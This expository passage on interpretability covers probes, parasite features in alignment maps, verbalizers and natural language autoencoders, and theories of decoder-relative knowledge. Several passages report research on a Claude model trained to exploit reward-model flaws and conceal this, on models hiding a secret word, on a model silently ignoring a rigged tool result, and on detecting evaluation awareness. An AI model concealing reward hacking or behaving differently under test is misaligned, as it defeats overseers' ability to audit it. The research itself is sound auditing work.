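Restricting φ to linear maps excludes the serial-number construction, but linear maps can still create variables the network does not have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented rule of grammar under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent English model produces "The woman next to the counter is", so it does not follow this rule.

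They add one unit to such a model. The unit records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. A linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

Let g be the added unit, which is −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Let n be the value along the direction that later layers use to choose the verb, negative for singular and positive for plural. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Define z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g, which is an invertible linear map, and copy z₁ from "woman" into "man".

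| Activations | g | n | z₁ = g | z₂ = n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" (base) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "woman" (source) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | is |
| "man" after the swap | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | are |

The swap keeps z₂ at 0, and since n = z₂ + g, raising g from −1 to +1 also raises n from −1 to +1. The model now produces "are", as the invented rule predicts. Swapping in the other direction lowers n to −3 and leaves the verb singular, which also fits the rule.

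Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The map reads a direction that separates the inputs and writes the result into an unrelated direction that controls the output. They prove that a linear map can do this whenever a layer has two suitable directions. The map multiplies the difference between the two classes by some factor, which has to be large enough to carry every input across the boundary between outputs. It also has to be small enough that ordinary variation within a class, multiplied by the same factor, does not carry any input across by accident. If the two directions are perpendicular, a suitable factor λ exists when

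(largest shift needed) / (gap between classes) < λ < (distance to the boundary) / (spread within a class)

Tight, well-separated classes make this easy to satisfy, and networks often group their inputs in that way.

Rotations are harder to exploit because they cannot amplify a difference. In the example, a swap along the direction halfway between g and n would raise both by 1, leaving n at 0, exactly on the boundary. If the model stored gender as −3 and +3 instead, the swap would raise n by 3, to +2, and the verb would become plural. A separate theorem shows that rotations can also find parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

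The invented rule would fail a more complete test. If both the base and the source have the subject "woman", the swap changes nothing and the model still produces "is", although the rule requires "are". The proofs also require the unaltered network to agree with the algorithm. The gender example is fairly harmless because nobody who looked at the model's ordinary answers would believe the rule. A parasite feature is more dangerous when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers.

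### Agreement and addition in real models

Sutter and colleagues looked for the gender rule in real models, with no added unit. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map applied a rotation, then a linear step on two of the rotated coordinates. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others.

In Pythia-1b, the more flexible maps made gender control the verb much more strongly than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map multiplied the odds of the verb form that the rule predicts by about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation. But in GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation was at least as effective, multiplying the odds by about 13, compared with 12 for the best flexible map. The researchers leave open whether rotations had found a parasite feature in that model.

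They then moved activations to different points on the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded the verb. For the invented rule, masculine and feminine subjects differed along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the other. For real subject–verb agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produced plural ones. The differences between ordinary inputs therefore affected the output only for the real rule.

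The second experiment concerned an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed in a benchmark for interpretability methods. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, carries the one and gets 91. The researchers suggested that language models might also represent whether there is a one to carry. If they do, copying this variable from "18 + 11", which has no carry, into "27 + 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81.

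Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such additions. Earlier work had failed to find the carry variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible maps controlled it. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the model carries the one.

Sutter and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it. The first comes from deleting the plane that the map used:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
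|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.1% |
| After deleting the plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| After deleting random planes (average of 10) | 99.12% |

The model could add almost as well without the plane. Later layers may have compensated for its removal, so this result alone does not prove that the model makes no use of the plane.

Their other test is more convincing. They trained new maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Nobody thinks the model subtracts 3 when there is no 1 to carry, yet for every number, at least 96.6% of the swaps succeeded. This works like a control task for interventions. Even a perfect score for changes of 10 would beat these arbitrary alternatives by at most 3.4 points, so the score is very weak evidence for a carry variable.

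It also isn't evidence that the variable is missing, because the model might represent the carry in a nonlinear form that these maps cannot capture.

Another experiment shows that testing on new words can miss parasite features. Llama had to label the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make the topic of the sentence, entertainment or food, control the label regardless of the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives absent from its training, the map still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The random Pythia model had failed a similar test because its map depended on particular names. Llama distinguishes entertainment from food even for new nouns, so the map generalises by connecting two real directions that Llama itself does not connect.

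### The dispute over illusions

An earlier exchange raised a narrower form of the same problem. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, Makelov and colleagues (2024) described "interpretability illusions", which combine two perpendicular directions. The first separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second affects the output but is dormant, meaning it does not vary between ordinary inputs. Swapping values along a direction between these two turns the inputs' difference along the first into a change along the second, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they rely on the network's null space, the set of directions that its later computation ignores.

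Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that using the null space does not make an intervention wrong. A small example supports them. Suppose an early layer stores the subject's number in an activation p, and a later layer uses only the sum of p and another activation, q. Raising p by 2 is equivalent to raising both activations by 1, which changes the sum, and then raising p by 1 while lowering q by 1, which does not. Half of the change therefore lies in the null space, even though p is where the network stores the number. Banning such interventions would mean rejecting a correct finding.

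This objection does not apply to parasite features because they do not depend on the null space. The direction that separates the inputs may have a real function elsewhere, as a gender direction does when a model chooses between "he" and "she". The direction that controls the output may also be active in ordinary use. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the illusions as a special case and attribute the problem to connecting two directions that are causally unrelated in the network.

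They admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define, and offer two conditions that should normally be enough: the directions represent unrelated concepts, such as gender and verb number, or moving along one leaves the effect of the other unchanged. English grammar is understood well enough to see that the concepts in the gender example are unrelated. In the addition example, carrying a one and adding ten are closely related, so a researcher has to judge whether the model connects them by looking at its internal workings, which the alignment was supposed to reveal. The extra tests with arbitrary numbers help because the researcher doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

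### Reading and writing

A linear swap of a single coordinate always has the form

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w, with r · w = 1

Here r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes in. In the gender example, r measures g alone, while w changes both g and n. A linear probe has only a reading direction, so a linear alignment map has more freedom than the probe it might be used to check. A rotation makes the two directions equal, which removes much of this freedom. A nonlinear map can write something different for every pair of inputs, and the 2025 theorem shows that this is enough to imitate any algorithm for the task.

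Interventions can show that later layers respond to a change, which no decoder can show on its own. They can therefore distinguish the two versions of the cabinet network, which give every probe the same results. If the researcher sets *a* to match the subject's number, only the network that relies on *a* alone will reliably pick the right verb. This test doesn't require training a map, because the example states what *a* and *b* mean. In a real network, however, researchers have to find the variable before they can change it, and the family of maps they search determines which variables they can find.

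Interventions, like probes, can use maps that are too strict or too flexible. Rotations failed to find a carry variable in Llama, but they may be too strict if the model stores it in another form. Slightly more flexible maps found one, but they could find a variable for subtracting three just as easily. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps where there is reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity. Probing researchers had already reached the same compromise, so interventions cannot settle which decoder is right without independent evidence about how the network stores its information.

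## Should a description in words set the standard?

Probes and interventions both start from a variable that a researcher has chosen. Someone has to label sentences as plural, or propose an algorithm that carries a one, before anyone can look for plurality or the carry in the activations. A description in words needs no such choice, so it can reveal something that nobody thought to test. One argument for requiring such a description is that a claim about what a network knows is a sentence, and people can check it or act on it only if they can read it. By this standard, a network knows whatever a verbalizer can put into words when given only the network's activations.

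An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a verbalizer to describe the model's activations, and the descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. A probe might also have detected the language, but nobody would have had a reason to train one.

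### Reading words off a layer

The simplest way to turn activations into words is to apply the model's own output weights, W, before the last layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses them to score every token from the activations h of an earlier layer:

scores = W · norm(h)

Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size. The tokens with the highest scores are the description. Unlike a probe, the lens has no trained weights, so it cannot learn a task. But using it assumes that earlier layers store information in the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true of late layers and much less true of early ones.

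The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), adds a linear map for each layer and trains it to make the scores match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it tends to skip ahead to the output. Suppose a model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Training rewards the tuned lens for showing "8", even at a layer where the model has so far worked out only "spider".

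Apart from the rescaling, both lenses are linear, so they do little computation of their own. Their weakness is that they describe an activation vector as a list of single tokens. If a lens ranked "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", that would indicate which verb is coming, but not whether the network represents the subject as plural.

### Asking a model about activations

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses a whole language model as the decoder. The researcher takes an activation vector from the model under study and inserts it into a second model as that model processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The second model then completes the sentence. If the second model is a copy of the first, it needs no training. Otherwise, the researcher first fits a linear map, plus a shift, from the first model's activations to the second's.

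LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Its training examples come from conversations where an earlier instruction determined some property, such as that the assistant would talk about quantum mechanics, so the researchers know the right answers. Activation oracles, from Karvonen and colleagues, add other training tasks, such as using the activations to classify a text or predict its words.

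A question can suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles, simply rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked to explain a response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, invented a reason involving memorable brand names. An oracle asked whether a model took the user to be Russian could likewise just guess "yes". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to a description that mentions Russian unprompted.

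### Rebuilding activations from text

A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor labelled answers. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation vector h, in place of a token's vector in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The second model, the reconstructor, reads only z and outputs an estimate of the original vector, AR(z). Training minimises

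L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activation vectors and the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same vector, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

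where h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Plain copies of the target do not train well, because they have never received a middle layer's activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both models on these summaries paired with the target's activations, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even though the FVE rose.

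An explanation could also make reconstruction easy by copying out the input. Explanations sometimes quote the input but cannot reproduce all of it, because the researchers trained on activations from texts longer than the explanations.

They then tested explanations on five tasks with known answers, such as classifying the text the target had read. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On classification, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers add that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results are therefore useful for comparing autoencoders, but they do not show that the activations were needed.

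A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to find the hidden motive without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

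This result is useful for auditing, but it is weaker evidence about particular activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, whose training had included made-up documents about the flaws. Its explanations may therefore have drawn on what it learned from those documents. This may not matter to an auditor, since the target learned the same information. But the explanation would then be wrong about what the target was representing at that token.

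### Answers that don't need the activations

A verbalizer can draw on the activations, on the input text it recovers from them, and on its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources for Patchscopes and LatentQA. They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from ordinary use of the model.

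Their first test used questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the maker of a product. The verbalizer had to answer from the target's activations. For comparison, the same language model answered from the input text alone. These are average accuracies over six kinds of question:

| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Input text only |
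|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

A verbalizer's score, like a probe's, needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only the input. Here, access to the activations gave no advantage over that baseline on average.

Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from this imperfect reconstruction. It got 64% right, the same as LatentQA, so a verbalizer could reach that score by recovering the text and answering from it. We can't tell from the score whether LatentQA works this way.

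Verbalizers did much worse when they came from a different model family than the target. On activations from layer 15 of Llama, a LatentQA verbalizer based on Llama averaged 61%, while one based on Ministral averaged about 8%. Ministral's score on the input text shows that it has the facts, so it probably couldn't get enough from Llama's activations to identify the subject. A verbalizer based on the target model may do better mainly because it already uses the same coordinates.

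Li and colleagues tested for knowledge that only the target has by training target models on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes matched what the person's name would suggest. In another, they shuffled the attributes, and in a third they invented both the names and the attributes. The table shows average accuracy for Llama over the six attributes.

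| Attributes | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the name | 23% | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizers did best when they could guess from the name. When LatentQA read activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. The scores of zero are weaker evidence than they appear, because a verbalizer may be unable to write an invented word it has never seen, even if the activations identify it.

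The researchers therefore trained verbalizers on the invented biographies too. Patchscopes then averaged 35% and LatentQA 24% on targets that had learned the biographies. They next applied such verbalizers to an ordinary Llama that had not learned them, where a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. Patchscopes averaged 37% and LatentQA 27%. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the verbalizers did about as well on this Llama as on the targets that had learned the biographies.

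However, a linear probe trained on the knowledgeable target's activations averaged only 25%. The attributes may have been hard to extract by any method, so these results do not show that verbalizers ignore information that is easy to read.

Li and colleagues' main tests did not cover natural language autoencoders, but a different experiment gives a more favourable result for them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each altered model's and had an autoencoder describe the difference. It recovered the secret word for most of the altered models. They also found that an autoencoder trained for one model can be used on lightly altered versions of that model without retraining. This design is better than auditing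 a model with a copy of itself, because an autoencoder that has never learned the secret word cannot supply it from memory.

### Why a false explanation can reconstruct well

A natural language autoencoder's score depends on whether the reconstructor can recover the activations, and a false explanation can serve that purpose as well as a true one. Let s be a rule that exchanges explanations in pairs, so that "the text is about dogs" becomes "the text is about bread" and vice versa. Change the verbalizer so that it writes s(z) wherever it used to write z, and change the reconstructor so that it reverses the exchange before doing anything else. Then

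AR_new(s(z)) = AR(s⁻¹(s(z))) = AR(z)

The new verbalizer describes texts about dogs as texts about bread, but every reconstruction is unchanged, and so are L and FVE. High FVE therefore cannot establish that the explanations are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) likewise argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation vector while describing it wrongly. Hewitt's "id" box, which outputs a serial number for each formula, is the extreme case.

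Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but they would miss the swap of dogs and bread, because the new reconstructor would still map a French sentence about bread to dogs.

The training objective does not prevent such an exchange, so the truth of the explanations depends heavily on the summaries used at the start and on a penalty for moving too far from that starting point. Zhang and Turner (2026) varied the initial summaries. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting autoencoders reached similar reconstruction accuracy, although their explanations differed in plausibility. With ordinary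 summaries, the explanations became less plausible during training. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the starting summaries led an autoencoder towards the truth.

The objective can also fail to reward true information. Suppose activation vectors have length 1 and point right, left, up or down with equal probability. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four. For vectors of length 1, the squared error of a guess u is

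‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h · u)

If h is equally likely to point right or left, h · u averages zero for every u, so the expected error is 2, the same as with no explanation. Because the reconstructor outputs only one guess, halving the possibilities does not lower the expected error here.

Lek and colleagues use this example to motivate a different reward. Their reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activations along with the explanation and must remove the noise. In that setting "horizontal" does help, because it excludes "up" and "down" when the noisy copy leaves them possible.

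### How often the explanations are false

The explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues collected contained many invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular royal chronicle. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

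Lek and colleagues measured this in the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models. One language model answered questions from the explanation alone and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another split each explanation into claims and checked them against the target's input text.

| Target model | Classification | Picking the continuation | Claims without support |
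|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can evidently be useful even if most of its claims are unsupported. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained several names, all wrong, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Some of them resemble the end of the true surname, which might help a reconstructor.

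The last column counts a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. Some true claims about a model's activations would fail that test, so the column does not measure how often the explanations are wrong about the network. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 had read only the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, its activations apparently contained a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". An explanation that mentioned the rabbit could count as unsupported even though it would be right about the model. The wrong names for the performer can't be defended in this way.

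The two research teams disagree about the effect of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects both rose with FVE. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96, which partly reflects the worse writing that both teams observed. The studies used different target models and judges, so each team could be right about its own case. Neither found the improvement one would expect if reconstruction favoured true claims.

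With the noise-removal reward, the final share of unsupported claims was lower in all three models: 71.9% instead of 83.7% for Qwen, 60.8% instead of 77.8% for Gemma, and 72.8% instead of 81.3% for Apertus. Usefulness stayed about the same. Even with this improvement, most claims had no support in the text.

Changing or deleting a claim can show how much the reconstructor relies on it, but a claim it relies on may still be untrue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so they consider this a weak check. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changes a claim to its opposite and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. He also describes a case where the reconstruction depends on wording that states something false.

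### What stays out of words

Requiring a description can also be too strict. A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 8,500 bits, since each token carries up to 17. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,500 bits. Most possible vectors therefore have no description of that length that identifies them exactly. Real activations vary far less, but a full description is still not guaranteed.

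Even simple properties can be easier to read without words. Chalnev (2026), who independently developed a similar autoencoder, found that its descriptions identified the right activation vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Other facts about a network concern how many vectors are arranged. A verbalizer might describe one vector as "Tuesday", but finding that the days form a circle would require comparing the vectors for all seven.

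Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a network's activity is ready to be put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the activations would affect the last layer, at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J, and the lens is

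scores = W · norm(J h)

The logit lens is the special case where J leaves the activations unchanged. Because J is an average over many contexts, a high score for a word means that the activations generally make the model more likely to say it at some point, though not necessarily next.

Each word now has a direction in the activations. A few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can account for part of an activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues call that part the vector's J-space component. In the middle layers, this component explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain.

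The J-space component is small, but it had a large effect. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped its representation of that item for another item's, changing either the J-space component alone or everything else. In a second experiment, they did the same with the unstated middle step of a question, such as the spider in the question about legs.

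| Effect of the exchange | J-space component | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| New item among the model's top five words | 59% | 5% |
| Answer changes to fit the new middle step | 61% | 28% |

The first result follows partly from the method, since the lens looks for directions that affect what the model says. The second is more surprising because the model never has to say "spider" to answer the question about legs, yet exchanging spider for ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. Holding the J-space component fixed reduced the effect of everything else in the second experiment from 28% to 6%. Most of the variance in the model's representation of the middle step lay outside the J-space, but the representation affected the answer almost entirely through the J-space.

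Other abilities did not depend on the J-space. One task was to continue a passage whose lines were all about the same length, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. During this task, almost no number words appeared in the lens, and swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number words appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Under a standard based on this lens, the model would not count as knowing the line length while it was using it to place line breaks.

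The lens can also pick up words that have no effect on the model's output. When the model continued a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" scored highly, but replacing it with "French" had no effect on the continuation, which stayed in fluent Spanish. The word was also present when the model was asked which language the passage was in, and there the same replacement did change the answer.

It is uncertain how much of a network's activity words could describe, and we can't conclude that 90% of it is beyond description. Gurnee and colleagues use "verbalizable" for what the model itself is disposed to say, and their lens covers only words that are single tokens. A verbalizer can describe things the model would never mention, such as an unfinished word or an open bracket. Natural language autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance from text, but that figure probably overstates what the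 text describes, because the reconstructor is a language model and can fill in a lot. For example, if the text describes a passage as coming from a Korean chronicle, the reconstructor can add the formal style even if the text doesn't mention it. The two measurements also use different baselines, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Readable and true

An explanation can be easy to read but false, like the invented names for the performer. A probe's 4,096 weights may pick out a real feature of the network but mean nothing to a person. Readability matters most when researchers do not yet know what to look for, because a false lead then wastes only the time it takes to check. Before they rely on a particular claim, they need evidence from outside the explanation that it is true.

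Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used explanations the same way in another case, where they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before the tool responded. The researchers then used a separate method to trace which internal features had contributed to the answer, and found that the model had relied more on its own earlier result than on the tool's.

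They also edited the explanation for the carrot couplet, replacing the rabbit and its rhymes with a mouse, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can translate a change of wording into an effective change of activations. The result is weaker evidence that the original explanation was true, because the edit might only promote words about mice. A second experiment avoided that problem by changing "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then chose odd numbers more often, though neither edited word was a number. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was sensitive to small details, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public service.

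Some claims about a model cannot be checked against an independent answer, such as whether it suspects that it is being tested. Safety researchers want to know this because a model might behave better if it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 tokens of each response and recorded whether any of them mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, this happened for more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it. The explanations therefore seem to reflect something real, at least in aggregate. But in a blackmail evaluation, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test while the explanations for the neighbouring tokens did not mention one. The researchers recommend using the rate only to compare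 evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes that it is being tested.

Descriptions also take a lot of computation. An autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation vector, so it is impractical to apply to the whole of a long conversation, whereas a linear probe computes only one weighted sum per vector. If the explanations for a few conversations keep mentioning the user's native language, researchers can train a probe for that property, run it on the remaining conversations, and use an intervention to test whether the model uses the property.

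## Does the knowledge belong to the network or to whoever decodes it?

Probes, alignment maps and verbalizers are all external to the network, and researchers can improve them without changing its weights. Suppose a new kind of probe extracts a property that earlier probes missed. The network now knows more if knowledge is a relation between a network and a decoder, but what it knows has not changed if knowledge depends on the network's own procedures.

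### A lower bound on what?

Hewitt gives two replies to this case. One is to accept the odd result that what a network knows depends on the people trying to access it, so it changes when they do. The other is that the new method existed before anyone found it, so the knowledge was extractable all along and Monday's researchers had only a lower bound on it. He calls extraction methods "constructive proofs of lower bounds of the network's knowledge".

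With no limit on decoders, every extraction gives a lower bound on the mutual information I(Z; R), which equals I(Z; X) when different inputs always produce different activations. In that case, the bound is on what the input itself reveals about the property. The same holds for an untrained network and for Hewitt's "id" box, which he says knows nothing. The reply therefore works only if the decoder's computation is capped.

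Let K_c(R) be the V-information that R provides when the family contains every decoder that takes at most c steps. A decoder that extracts 0.8 bits within c steps proves that K_c(R) is at least 0.8. K_c(R) does not depend on whether anyone has found the best decoder, so the reply that a decoder's result is a lower bound now makes sense.

It still doesn't fit Hewitt's own definition, by which a system knows what it makes *easier* to predict. That is a comparison with the input:

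gain = K_c(R) − K_c(X)

Extracting something from the activations gives a lower bound on the first term only. To show that the gain is large, a researcher also needs an upper bound on the second term, which requires a proof that no permitted decoder could do better on the raw input. Such proofs exist for simple families, such as log-linear decoders predicting the exclusive-or of two fair bits. For most larger families, researchers only know the best decoder they have found so far.

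Raising the cap can even reduce the gain. Adding the product *ab* to *a* and *b*, for example, gives a gain of 1 bit for log-linear decoders but none for two-layer ones. By Hewitt's definition, a network can therefore count as knowing less when researchers use a better decoder.

A defender of decoder-relative knowledge can accept all of this. Whether a stated family of decoders can extract a property from a layer depends on both the family and the layer, but it is still a matter of fact, just as it is a fact whether a key opens a lock. The defender must also accept that "the network knows" has no meaning until someone names the family.

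### Explicit means cheap to access

Hewitt's example of the two primes suggests that the cap should depend on how much work decoding takes. He adds that if an even number were described as the next one after a given even number, he would know it, because finding it takes little work.

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed that information is explicit if a system can access it in constant time, meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the size of the problem.

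The form of a representation determines which properties are easy to access. For example, we can write the same number as 8,633 or as 89 × 97. The first form makes the number's size easy to judge, but we have to factor it to find its primes. The second form shows the prime factors, but we have to multiply them to find out whether the number is greater than 8,600. A claim that a layer's information is explicit is therefore incomplete unless it names the property.

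An older view ties explicitness to physical form instead of ease of access. According to *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005), the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that content is explicit only if a distinct physical unit, a symbol, encodes it. If a network spread plurality over thousands of activations that also encoded other features, plurality would fail this test, but it would still be explicit by ease of access as long as a decoder could read it with one weighted sum. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a position between the two views and treats explicitness as a continuous dimension, which suits measures such as V-information and description length because they give amounts instead of a yes or no.

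Steiner also distinguishes what is explicit *in* a system from what is explicitly known *by* it. The human visual system processes much information that the person never becomes conscious of. Similarly, a probe that uses little computation can show that a property is explicit in a layer without showing that the rest of the network has access to it.

Requiring a decoder to run in constant time does not limit its size for any particular network. Constant time describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, but a given layer always has the same number of activations, such as 4,096. Any decoder of fixed size therefore meets the requirement on that layer, even if it has a trillion weights. Researchers have to choose a specific limit, such as one weighted sum or 100 hidden units, and they cannot determine which to use from the amount of computation needed for access alone. They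 could avoid an arbitrary choice by using only the procedures that the network itself has.

### Agents who know every consequence

Logicians encountered the problem of unlimited computation in their theories of what agents know. In standard epistemic logic, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. Write x ~ x′ if the agent would have the same information in situations x and x′. Then

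K(φ) holds at x if φ is true at every x′ with x′ ~ x

If the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then both are true in every situation compatible with what it knows. ψ is therefore true in all of those situations too, so the agent knows ψ. The agent also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all situations. This is called logical omniscience. For example, someone who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win.

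We can apply the same definition to a layer by writing x ~ x′ when inputs x and x′ produce the same activations. The network knows the value of Z if Z has that value for every input that produces those activations. If this is true for every input, H(Z | R) is zero and an unlimited decoder can always determine Z. Conversely, if H(Z | R) is zero, the network knows the value of Z for every input with nonzero probability. An unlimited decoder is therefore equivalent to a logically omniscient agent.

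If every input produces different activations, each set of activations can come from only one input, so the network knows every property that its input determines. A transformer with random weights that has read a 600-digit number would know the number's prime factors, even if nobody can compute them.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), keep this notion and call it implicit knowledge. An engineer designing a system of communicating computers can usefully say that each machine knows whatever follows from the messages it has received, whether or not the machine could work it out. But a machine that has to act on its knowledge must be able to compute it, so they define a second notion, algorithmic knowledge.

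### An agent's own algorithm

Halpern and colleagues divide an agent's state into data, ℓ, and an algorithm, A. Given a statement φ and the data, the algorithm outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ when

A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

"No" means that the agent does not know that φ is true, which is different from knowing that φ is false. "?" means that the agent cannot compute whether it knows φ.

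Take the statement "8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 90". It is true, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. It is also true in every situation where the number is 8,633, so anyone who has been given the number knows it implicitly. Here are three agents with different data and algorithms:

| Data | Algorithm | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 8,633 | Divide by the first ten primes, then stop | ? |
| 8,633 | Divide by each prime below 90 in turn | Yes, at the 24th division |
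| 8,633 and 89 | Divide by the stored number | Yes, at the first division |

The first agent gives up at 29, so it has implicit knowledge of the statement but no algorithmic knowledge. The last agent is like someone who holds the key to a cipher. With a 600-digit number, the second agent's method would be hopeless, but the last agent would still need only one division. Halpern and colleagues say that someone who intercepts an encrypted message has implicit knowledge of the message, and only the key holder has explicit knowledge of it. They add that the key can count as data or as part of the algorithm, depending on the application.

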